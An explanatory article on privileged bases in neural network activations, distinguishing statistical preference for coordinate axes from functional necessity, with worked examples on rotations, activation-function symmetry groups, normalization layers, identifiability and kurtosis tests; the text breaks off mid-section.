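# Favoured and Required Bases in Neural Networks: Statistical Preference versus Functional Necessity

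## Coordinates, bases and two claims about them

In neural network research, a "privileged basis" is a coordinate system that is somehow special for a layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces when it processes an input. The phrase is used mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks. It matters there because it affects whether a researcher can learn anything by looking at one coordinate at a time. People have used the phrase for two properties, and a network can have either without the other. One is that training has concentrated structure on certain coordinates. The other is that a change of coordinates would alter the layer's computation.

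### Activations and their axes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation vector. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A basis is a set of directions that serve as axes for describing points in that space. The native basis is the one in which the computer stores and runs the network, with one axis per unit.

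Nothing stops a researcher from describing the same points with other axes. A rotation is a change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles. Mathematically it is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix O, whose inverse O⁻¹ is simply its transpose Oᵀ. (This definition also lets in reflections.)

Most of a layer's computation is linear. The layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Elementwise nonlinearities, which are functions that act on each coordinate separately, come between these linear maps. The best known is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

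The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream for every token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers work on one token at a time. Each MLP layer applies an elementwise nonlinearity to its own hidden layer, which typically has four times as many units as the stream has coordinates.

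Before a layer uses the stream, a normalization layer rescales it. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number (the normalization gain) and adds a learned offset. The gain is a fixed multiplication, so one can fold it into the next weight matrix, as Elhage and colleagues point out, even though it looks tied to the native axes.

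The optimizer is the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Adam, a popular alternative, also divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Rotating a network's parameters, training it with SGD and rotating back gives the same result as ordinary training. With Adam the result generally differs, because the division happens weight by weight, in the native axes. The optimizer affects the final weights, but it is not one of the operations the trained network performs.

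### Rotating a hidden layer

The simplest case of free axes is a network with two linear layers and no nonlinearity, an example that Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use to open their paper. The network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activation vector is W₁x. Multiply that vector by any orthogonal matrix O, and let the next matrix undo the rotation:

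W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The hidden numbers are now different, but the output is unchanged. An individual hidden unit could therefore stand for anything, and inspecting it reveals nothing that the output depends on.

For example, suppose the hidden vector for some input is (5, 0) and the next layer has weights 2 and 1, so the output is 10. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) sends (5, 0) to (3, −4), which has the same length. The compensating weights W₂O⁻¹ are 2 and −1, and the output is 2·3 + (−1)·(−4) = 10, as before.

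If we add a ReLU after the hidden layer, it leaves (5, 0) unchanged in the original axes, and the output is still 10. In the rotated axes, it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), and the compensating weights give 6. Other weights could restore the output of 10 for this input, but no choice of weights works for every input. For example, a second input has the hidden vector (2.6, 1.8) and an output of 7 in the original network. The rotation sends this vector to (3, −1), which ReLU also turns into (3, 0). The two inputs now have the same hidden vector, so no later matrix can give them different outputs.

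Whether a hidden layer can be rotated freely depends on where the nonlinearity sits in the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a small network that compresses its input with a matrix W, expands it with Wᵀ, and applies a ReLU only at the end. The output depends on W only through the product WᵀW. Replacing W with OW, where O is orthogonal, leaves this product unchanged because WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW. The hidden layer can therefore be rotated without changing the output, even though the network is nonlinear.

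### One phrase, several definitions

The phrase "privileged basis" goes back at least to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), which explains it in two ways. Elhage and colleagues first say that the residual stream has no privileged basis because one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that touch it, "without changing model behavior". This explanation is about the function the network computes. Later they say a privileged basis occurs when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions", which concerns what training is likely to produce. A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image. They classify the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream as lacking one. Both explanations support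 this classification, which is probably why nobody felt a need to choose between them.

The 2022 papers from the same group relied on the second explanation. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that where only linear operations surround a vector, one can insert any invertible matrix M before it and M⁻¹ after it without changing the result. A coordinate-wise function such as ReLU breaks this symmetry, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that features will line up with the axes. Olah's companion note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares activations to computer memory. Instructions that act on bytes encourage programmers to keep related information in one byte, and he thinks an activation function similarly encourages features to align with single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* then explicitly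 defined a privileged basis as one in which there is an incentive for features to align with the axes, though "this doesn't necessarily mean they will". Alignment can fail because a layer may represent more features than it has units, and then the features cannot each have their own axis.

From the start, that definition has covered two different things. Looking for the simplest toy model with a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues name two ways to get one: add an activation function to the hidden layer, or apply L1 regularization to it. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the training objective based on the sum of the absolute values of the activations. This sum depends on the axes. It is 5 for the vector (5, 0) and 7 for (3, −4), the same vector after the rotation above. The penalty can therefore lead training to favour some axes over others. But it applies only during training, and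 the hidden layer of the trained network is still linear, so anyone can rotate it freely.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training, is a similar case. The LessWrong post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output* reports that weights in "otherwise rotation invariant models" aligned with the axes, but only at dropout rates above about 50%.

In 2023, researchers began to work backwards from activations to infer whether a basis was privileged. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which is hard to reconcile with the stream's coordinates being arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for a general test. They argued that if features pointed in random directions, the values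 in an activation vector should follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) of 3. They found far heavier tails and concluded that the basis was privileged. They ruled out the obvious architectural causes and mainly suspected the Adam optimizer, so their use of "privileged" no longer fits the 2022 definition, in which the incentive comes from the architecture.

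Later writers use "privileged basis" in both senses. The title of another LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes sense only in the statistical sense, since a finished network contains no optimizer. Brown and colleagues bring up both senses in one paragraph. They remark that the interpretability literature often takes a privileged basis for granted in layers with elementwise operations, and then turn to the outliers in the residual stream, which has no obvious elementwise operation. Their own experiments test whether retraining the later layers can undo a rotation, which is a question about function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) is more careful than most because it treats the privileged basis as given by the network's construction and leaves open whether activations align with it, lie away from it or have no relation to it.

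### The two claims and the four cases

It helps to give each claim its own name.

Statistical preference: the activations or weights have structure along certain axes that they lack along randomly rotated axes.

A basis is functionally necessary at a point in a network if changing the axes there changes the function the network computes in a way that no adjustment of the adjacent linear weights can undo.

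Evidence that a basis is favoured comes from measuring a trained network in several coordinate systems. Whether a basis is required depends on the operations immediately before and after the vector, and a researcher can often settle this with algebra before training. Neither claim implies the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | **Not required**: linear weights can absorb a rotation | **Required**: they cannot |
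|---|---|---|
| **Not favoured**: native axes look like random ones | Any axes will do, and none stand out | The computation depends on the axes, but the activations show no sign of it |
| **Favoured**: structure sits on the native axes | Some coordinates stand out, but one could rotate them away at no cost | The computation depends on the axes, and the activations line up with them |

None of the four cases is unusual. The linear network above belongs in the top left when it starts from random weights and is trained with SGD. Adding an L1 penalty on its hidden layer moves it to the bottom left. The bottom right is what most people have in mind when they talk about neurons. For example, when Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer of their toy model, many units came to represent one feature each.

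Every ReLU network with Gaussian random weights starts in the top right cell. A Gaussian random matrix has the same distribution after any rotation, so the weighted sums entering the ReLU have no more structure on the native axes than on any others. But the ReLU acts on the native axes, so rotating those sums first makes it give the same output for some inputs that the network had kept distinct. It is harder to say whether trained networks ever stay in that cell.

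### One study, read in opposite ways

Confusing the two claims can lead a reader to mistake a result for its opposite. A 2026 LessWrong post by Guda, *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, begins with the principle that a model should compute the same function if one rotates the residual stream and the weights together. Guda then writes, "that's not the way trained models work", and cites the 2023 study of the residual stream as showing that models have a privileged basis.

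In the 2023 study, Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained transformer together with its weights, saw almost no change in its performance, and called the model "genuinely rotation-invariant". They also wrote that "Transformers do not rely on a privileged basis to train and function properly", although the article's title refers to privileged bases in transformers. Both are true, because the quotation is about function and the title is about statistics, but a reader could easily confuse the two. Guda summarises the statistical finding accurately: a few fixed coordinates develop properties that the rest lack, and the study traced this mostly to Adam without claiming a full explanation. Guda's only mistake is in what he infers from this about rotation. Three years earlier, Brown and colleagues concluded from the same study that transformers can learn rotationally invariant representations in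 the residual stream.

In Guda's defence, not every rotation of an ordinary residual stream is harmless. The 2023 study rotated a transformer with a modified normalization layer, which did not subtract the average and used a single gain for all coordinates. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024), which Guda uses against the study, derives which changes to a transformer's weights leave its output unchanged. With LayerNorm, the only rotations of the stream that do so are those that keep the vector of all ones fixed, because subtracting the average singles out that direction. But this restriction follows from the arithmetic of LayerNorm and concerns one direction, which is not a native axis. It has nothing to do with the outlier coordinates and would also hold in a network without them.

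## What it means for a computation to need a particular basis

The method for finding which rotations LayerNorm allows works for every component of a network. At any point in the network, we can list the invertible matrices that could be inserted there and then cancelled by adjusting the neighbouring linear weights. The fewer matrices on the list, the more tightly the computation fixes its axes. If the list includes every invertible matrix, the computation needs no particular basis at that point, but if it includes only the matrices that reorder the coordinates, the axes are fixed except for their order.

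### Changes that the weights can absorb

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, make this precise for a layer that applies a function σ to each coordinate. An invertible matrix A is on the list if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

In other words, changing the axes before the function has the same effect as some linear change after it. The weights on either side can then hide the change. Replace the incoming weights W₁ by AW₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ by W₂B⁻¹, and the network computes

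W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x) = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

which is what it computed before. (If the layer has a bias b, it becomes Ab.) Combining two matrices on the list gives another one, and so does inverting one, so the list is what mathematicians call a group. Godfrey and colleagues call it the intertwiner group of σ. I​t is the layer's symmetry group in the sense that matters here.

Without a nonlinearity, σ(x) = x, so B = A always works and the group contains every invertible matrix. Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input, as their example of this case.

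### A 45-degree rotation and a ReLU

ReLU is different, and two dimensions are enough to see why. Let Q rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

Q = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

If a matrix M could undo this rotation after the ReLU, so that M·ReLU(Qx) = ReLU(x) for every x, then two inputs would determine M completely.

- For x = (1, −1), the rotated vector Qx is (√2, 0), and ReLU leaves it alone. The original network would have produced ReLU(x) = (1, 0). So M must send (√2, 0) to (1, 0).
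- For x = (1, 1), Qx is (0, √2), and the original output is (1, 1). So M must send (0, √2) to (1, 1).

The only matrix that does both is M = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. For x = (1, 0), Qx is (1/√2, 1/√2), which ReLU again leaves unchanged. M maps this to (1, 0.5), but the correct output is (1, 0). Since M was the only candidate, no matrix works.

The rotated ReLU in the earlier example failed because it gave two inputs the same hidden vector. A leaky ReLU never does this, because it multiplies negative numbers by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero, but it still fails when rotated. Repeating the calculation gives (1, (1 − s)/2), while the correct output is still (1, 0). The hidden vector keeps all the information about the input, but a linear layer cannot recover the correct outputs from it. The error disappears only at s = 1, where the leaky ReLU is the identity.

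The 45-degree angle is not special. Godfrey and colleagues point out that for a random rotation applied before the ReLU, with probability 1 no matrix applied after the ReLU can undo it on all inputs. When they retrained the later layers after such a rotation, the networks recovered less accuracy than after a permutation and rescaling.

### What each activation function leaves free

For ordinary activation functions, the matrices A in the group can reorder and rescale the coordinates but cannot mix them. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if the graph of σ is not a straight line, and σ is differentiable except at finitely many points, then A has only one nonzero entry in each row and column.

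Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, give a short proof for smooth functions. They treat the case B = A, but the same steps work in general. Write the condition for a single output coordinate:

σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) = b₁σ(x₁) + b₂σ(x₂) + …

Each term on the right involves only one coordinate, so differentiating the right side with respect to x₁ and then x₂ gives zero. The same derivative of the left side is a₁a₂σ″(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …). Since σ″ is nonzero somewhere, this is zero for all x only if a₁ or a₂ is zero. The same argument applies to every other pair, so at most one of the a's can be nonzero.

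For ReLU, the same argument uses the kink at zero instead of curvature. The left-hand side has a kink wherever a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … is zero, but the right-hand side has kinks only where some coordinate is zero. The two sides can therefore be equal only if the weighted sum contains a single coordinate.

What remains is to find out which rescalings σ tolerates:

- **ReLU and leaky ReLU** allow any positive factor, because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) when c is positive. A negative factor would swap the active and inactive sides.
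- **Tanh** allows a change of sign and nothing else.
- **GELU**, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, allows no rescaling at all. Near zero it behaves like t/2 + t²/√(2π). Replacing t by ct multiplies the first term by c and the second by c², and no single factor afterwards can match both unless c = 1.

Like GELU, the smooth function SiLU has only permutations in its group. So does the sigmoid function, which maps its input into the range from 0 to 1, but Li and colleagues note that because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), a network can flip the sign of a sigmoid unit if the next layer's bias absorbs the constant. Whether sign flips are also allowed therefore depends on whether biases count among the adjacent weights, but the coordinates don't mix in either case.

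Many current language models, including Llama and Qwen, use gated units instead of a plain activation function. In the SwiGLU version, the layer computes two vectors from its input, applies SiLU to one, and multiplies the two together coordinate by coordinate. Reordering the units is harmless if both vectors are reordered in the same way. Li and colleagues show that each unit can also be rescaled by any nonzero factor, because the factor can be applied to the vector that does not pass through SiLU and then divided out in the weights that multiply the product. Since the factor can be negative, the sign of each axis is arbitrary, but the layer still needs the axes themselves.

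Attention heads are much freer in their choice of basis. A head decides how strongly one token attends to another by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that applying any invertible matrix to the queries leaves these dot products unchanged if a compensating matrix is applied to the keys. Rotary position embeddings restrict this freedom. They encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key through an angle that depends on the position. Li and colleagues show that a per-coordinate rescaling can be moved from queries to keys only if it is the same for both members of each pair. More generally, the maps that commute with all these rotations are those that rotate and rescale within each pair, so a head with rotary embeddings needs the particular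 planes these pairs span but does not need particular axes within them.

### Normalization and the residual stream

The residual stream has no activation function acting on it, so its symmetries depend on the normalization layers. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use in place of LayerNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and does not subtract the average. A rotation R does not change the length of a vector, so

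RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x),

and the condition holds with A = B = R. The same is true if the layer then multiplies all coordinates by a single gain.

But a rotation of the residual stream must apply at every layer, because each layer adds its output to what is already there, and both must use the same axes. Every matrix that writes to the stream must therefore apply the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it must undo it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives the full statement, including that these changes leave the transformer's output exactly the same. The "adjacent" weights for the residual stream are therefore spread across the whole network.

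Most RMSNorm layers have a separate gain for each coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out how far these gains fix the axes if they are left in place. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, a rotation R is admissible only if RDRᵀ is also diagonal. Coordinates with the same gain can still be rotated into each other, but if all the gains differ, only permutations and sign flips are left. One layer with distinct gains is enough to impose this limit, but several layers can also impose it together. Sweeney examined five public models and found many ties within individual layers, but no two coordinates with the same gains in every layer. Even with this limit, coordinate 17 of one model could be the negative of coordinate 203 of another while both compute the same function.

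The gains are linear, however, so they can be folded into the next weight matrix, which restores full rotational freedom. Sweeney agrees, but keeps the gains separate because engineers who want to copy a list of important coordinates from one model to another need an operation that maps coordinates to coordinates. The definition of functional necessity used here allows adjustments to the adjacent linear weights, and folding is such an adjustment, so the gains do not make a basis necessary.

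Mean subtraction is a similar case, because it depends on the basis but can be moved out of LayerNorm. Flipping the sign of some coordinates changes the vector's average, and so changes LayerNorm's output. When Sweeney tried this on GPT-2, the output scores moved by as much as 105.8. Permitted relabellings of seven other models moved theirs by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. But subtracting the average is linear, so it can be folded into the weights. Theus and colleagues rewrite LayerNorm as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm and the gains, then fold the matrix into the weights that write to the stream, so that these only write vectors with an average of zero. Any rotation of the stream is then permitted.

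Van Nierop finds that LayerNorm allows only rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed. This is consistent with the result of Theus and colleagues, who replace LayerNorm with an equivalent, while van Nierop leaves it in place. Under either convention, the residual stream does not need its native axes.

The number of continuous parameters in each group roughly measures how much freedom each component leaves. The table shows this number for 1,000 coordinates.

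| Component | Changes that the weights can absorb | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible matrix | 1,000,000 |
| RMSNorm, single gain or gains folded away | Rotations | 499,500 |
| LayerNorm left in place, gains folded away | Of the rotations, those that keep the all-ones vector fixed | 498,501 |
| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | 1,000 |
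| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | 1,000 |
| Gated units (SwiGLU) | Permutations and nonzero rescalings | 1,000 |
| Tanh | Permutations and sign flips | 0 |
| GELU, SiLU | Permutations | 0 |

The number of free parameters is only a guide to how much of the basis a computation fixes. ReLU units and rotary pairs have the same number, but ReLU fixes every axis and rotary pairs fix none.

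### Can one not rewrite the function in other axes?

One objection is that any function can be written in any coordinates. If y = Qx are the new coordinates, then ReLU becomes the function that sends y to Q·ReLU(Q⁻¹y). A network with incoming weights QW₁, this function as its nonlinearity, and outgoing weights W₂Q⁻¹ computes exactly what the original did, so it is unclear in what sense the original needed the old axes.

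The algebra is correct, but the objection requires changing the activation function as well as the weights, and functional necessity concerns what changes to the weights alone can achieve. More importantly, the old axes are still present in the rewritten function. In the 45-degree example, the original ReLU has its kinks along the two coordinate axes, and the rewritten function has them along the two diagonals, which is where Q sends the axes. Someone given only the rewritten function could find the old axes by looking for the kinks.

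Godfrey and colleagues prove a general version of this. If ReLU's symmetry group maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then every ray in the set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction. The group therefore determines the axes. Rewriting the function in new coordinates rotates both the group and the rays.

The same rewriting leaves RMSNorm unchanged, because Q·RMSNorm(Q⁻¹y) equals RMSNorm(y), so the original axes can't be recovered from it. RMSNorm is like a circle, which has no long axis, whereas the previous function is like an ellipse, which still has one after a rotation makes its equation messier.

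The objection does show that it is imprecise to say ReLU needs the native basis. ReLU needs a particular set of directions in activation space, and these match the native basis only because programmers apply ReLU to the stored numbers. An engineer could store the same network in rotated coordinates and replace ReLU with the more complicated equivalent function, though the network would run more slowly. The computation would still need those directions, even though they would no longer be the native axes.

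### When behaviour alone fixes the hidden units

The groups above describe only changes that cancel locally. Identifiability theorems address whether weights altered in several layers at once could still compute the same function with hidden units along other axes. A network is identifiable if every network of the same architecture that computes the same function has the same weights, apart from the unavoidable symmetries in the order of the units and their scale or sign.

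According to Sweeney's summary, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network with one hidden layer of tanh units is irreducible, its function determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips of the hidden units. Irreducible means roughly that no unit is idle and no two units duplicate each other. Charles Fefferman gave conditions for deeper tanh networks two years later.

With ReLU, the kinks again make identification possible. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and each hidden unit contributes creases where the pieces meet. A first-layer unit's crease lies along a hyperplane in the input space, while a later unit's crease can bend where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. The creases therefore contain information about which units exist and which layer each is in. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this information in 2020 to reconstruct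 networks from their outputs.

Later theorems by Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert covered networks whose layers never get wider, and theorems by Elisenda Grigsby and colleagues covered networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, remove these restrictions. They prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weights. "Open" means that the weights remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change. In a network with identifiable weights, a hidden layer's axes are fixed more strongly than the local calculation shows, because no adjustment of the weights anywhere could compensate for a rotation.

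"Most" in the title refers to architectures, and an open set need not contain most of the possible weights or the weights that training finds. Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of networks that are not identifiable even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function. The theorem can't be used to determine whether a given trained network is identifiable.

Identification can also fail for simpler reasons, such as duplicate units. If two ReLU units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists the absence of such "twin" neurons as a necessary condition. Theus and colleagues use the same redundancy to match a narrow network with a wider one, splitting a ReLU unit into two whose combined contribution equals the original's.

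A less obvious redundancy appears in a network with three hidden units and outgoing weights of 1:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The two sides are equal for every input, but their hidden activations differ. For the input (1, 2), they are (1, 2, 0) on the left and (0, 0, 3) on the right. No reordering or rescaling of the hidden units turns one network into the other. Both networks have creases along the same three lines, but their units are active on opposite sides of each line. So input-output behaviour can determine where the hidden units switch without determining their activations.

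### Units that never switch

The condition σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) has to hold for every x, but a network in use receives only some inputs. The difference matters for ReLU units whose input is positive on all the data, because the ReLU then returns its input unchanged and the unit is linear on that data.

Suppose two such units always receive inputs between 1 and 3, and we rotate those inputs with the matrix Q from before. The first rotated value can be as low as −1.41, which ReLU would set to zero. Adding 2 to that unit's bias keeps the value positive, so both ReLUs still leave their inputs unchanged. The next layer can then subtract the 2 and undo the rotation. The output is exactly the same as before on all of the data, even though Q is not in ReLU's group.

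The difference would appear only on an unfamiliar input. If the two units received 1 and −1, the original layer would pass on (1, 0), and the rotated layer would pass on (1, −1) after the next layer's correction. Whether the units need their axes therefore depends on whether such inputs count. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) defines identifiability relative to a particular set of inputs, which may be finite. Grillo and Montúfar's results describe the other extreme, in which one knows the function on every possible input.

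So whether a layer needs its basis depends on the dataset as well as the activation function. Units that are always positive on the data can mix freely with each other, but a unit that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative generally cannot. A unit that is negative on only, say, one input in 10,000 strictly needs its axis, but rotating it with the always-positive units would affect the output on very few inputs.

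A basis can also be only weakly necessary because changing it causes little error. A GELU unit is never exactly linear, so its exact group contains only permutations, whatever the data. But when its input is above 3, its output differs from its input by less than 0.005. If several GELU units always stay in that range, the adjacent weights can absorb a rotation of them almost perfectly, provided the biases are adjusted as for ReLU.

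Rescaling a GELU unit causes a larger error, which Godfrey and colleagues measured using inputs from a standard normal distribution. For a large factor λ, the typical error is about 0.127λ, roughly a fifth of the typical size of the rescaled output. Under an exact test, this error and the tiny one above 3 would both count as failures. Theus and colleagues require only that the function stay approximately the same, which lets them match one neuron in a network with several in another. They found that such "soft" symmetries improved the models they obtained by averaging the weights of two trained networks.

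## What it means for activations to favour a basis statistically

A researcher needs data to tell whether a layer's activations favour a basis. She records the activations for many inputs, computes a statistic in the native axes, and recomputes it after each of several random rotations of the recorded vectors. If the native value lies well outside the range of the rotated values, the native axes have structure that random axes lack, at least by that statistic.

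### Comparing the native axes with random ones

The activation vectors for n inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X, with one column per coordinate. A rotation Q turns X into XQ. Rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so any systematic difference between X and XQ must come from how the vectors line up with the axes.

*Network Dissection* (2017) ran an early version of this test on a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. It counted the distinct visual concepts matched by individual units. A random rotation reduced the count by 80%, even though the rotated activations distinguished images exactly as well. Godfrey and colleagues found no such preference when they tested image networks at layers without an activation function. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units, and in one network the number increased.

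Whether a network appears to favour a basis can depend on the statistic used. *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (2025) applies the test to a network's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each hidden unit responds to a small change in each input. It reports a "random rotation ratio", which is above 1 if rotation disrupts structure in the table. The ratio was close to 1 for single entries in every kind of network tested, but noticeably higher for determinants of larger blocks in the networks for the XOR task.

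A single random rotation may be unusual by chance, so it is better to compare the native basis with several. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) used ten for one of its measures and counted the native basis as different only if its value exceeded the average of the ten by 1.96 standard deviations.

The researcher rotates recorded activations without running the network on the rotated values. A layer that feeds a ReLU and a layer that feeds another linear map could produce identical recordings. The test would then give the same results for both, even though only the ReLU depends on the choice of axes.

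### Why a random direction gives a kurtosis of 3

The usual statistic is kurtosis. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one activation vector, with average μ, it is

κ = mean of (xⱼ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xⱼ − μ)²]²

The fourth power in κ gives extreme values a lot of weight. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2023 study of the residual stream, compute κ separately for each token and then average over many tokens. Other work, including the post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian instead of 3.

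If no axis is special, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. Each feature should then have a random direction, which can be drawn by taking d independent samples from a Gaussian distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1, so its coordinates look like Gaussian samples. An activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, and sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues found heavy tails in a trained transformer's activations, but when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the heavy tails disappeared and the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

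The recipe works only with Gaussian numbers. By Maxwell's theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution with independent coordinates that stays the same under every rotation. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) uses this theorem to settle an old dispute in psychology. Factor analysis can reduce a student's answers on a long exam to two numbers. Psychologists then rotate the two axes until one seems to measure, say, linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability. Critics objected that the choice of rotation is arbitrary because every rotation fits the data equally well. The paper shows that this objection depends on the factors being Gaussian. If the factors are independent and have kurtosis above 3, the data determine the axes, apart from their order and sign.

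Rotation usually destroys heavy tails because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. With d independent coordinates, excess kurtosis shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with a residual connection, which preserves heavy tails because it carries each coordinate forward without averaging it with the others.

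### A spike in 1,000 dimensions

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, model an activation vector with one outlier as a spike on a single axis plus Gaussian noise. With 1,000 coordinates and a spike of 50,

x = 50e₁ + z,

where e₁ is the first axis and the entries of z are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The average of the coordinates is close to zero, so we can ignore it:

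- The average square is (50² + 1,000) / 1,000 = 3.5.
- The average fourth power is (50⁴ + 6·50² + 3·1,000) / 1,000 = 6,268.
- The kurtosis is 6,268 / 3.5² ≈ 512.

(The exact formula of Kaul and colleagues subtracts the average and gives 510.)

A random rotation sends e₁ to a random unit vector, whose entries have a typical size of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The spike now adds or subtracts about 1.6 at each coordinate, and the rotated noise is still Gaussian with variance 1. The vector's length is still about √3,500 ≈ 59 and the average square is still 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, but the kurtosis is now about 3.

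In the native axes, the first coordinate accounts for more than 99.9% of the sum of fourth powers. The other 999 coordinates alone have a kurtosis of 3. A kurtosis in the hundreds may therefore come from a single coordinate, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the basis is favoured.

Kurtosis can also fall as the number of outliers grows. If k of a layer's d coordinates are equally large and dwarf all the others, the kurtosis is about d/k. With 1,000 coordinates, one dominant coordinate gives a kurtosis of about 1,000, and ten give about 100. The maximum rises with the width of the layer, so raw values are hard to compare between models of different sizes.

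### When kurtosis misleads

The same formula gives a kurtosis of 3 when k is a third of d. Suppose each input sets 333 of the 1,000 coordinates to +1 or −1 at random and the rest to zero. The kurtosis is still 3 after a random rotation. But two thirds of the coordinates are exactly zero in the native axes, and almost none are after the rotation, so counting zeros would reveal a preference that can't be detected from kurtosis. Kurtosis is more reliable for sparser activations, because Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3.

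A more basic limit, Elhage and colleagues point out, is that the kurtosis can be 3 because the features' own activations are Gaussian. If each of 1,000 features has its own axis, and their activations are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the activation vectors have the same distribution in every rotated basis, so no statistic computed from them alone could find the axes. Finding them would require outside information, such as the concept labels in *Network Dissection*. Elhage and colleagues think this case is unlikely in practice because many features seem to be sparse, meaning inactive on most inputs.

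A kurtosis above 3 can also mislead if it comes from pooling many vectors. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), if the vectors in a high-dimensional dataset have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal, most one-dimensional projections look Gaussian, whatever other structure the data has. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) studies the more general case, in which the typical projection can be a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, which has heavy tails. For example, if half of the vectors in pure Gaussian noise are made three times as long, the pooled kurtosis is 3 × 41/25 ≈ 4.9, although no axis is special.

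Language models produce vectors of very different lengths. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens often had activations orders of magnitude longer than the rest and inflated the results. Computing kurtosis token by token, as Elhage and colleagues do, avoids the pooling problem. Comparing with rotated activations also avoids it, because the noise in the example has a kurtosis of 4.9 in every basis, so it's better to define statistical preference by this comparison than by a fixed threshold of 3.

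### Unequal magnitudes and the trace identity

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average over inputs before they compare coordinates. For each coordinate j, they take the root mean square of its activations over all inputs, sⱼ, and compute

Kurt(X) = mean of sⱼ⁴ / (mean of sⱼ²)²

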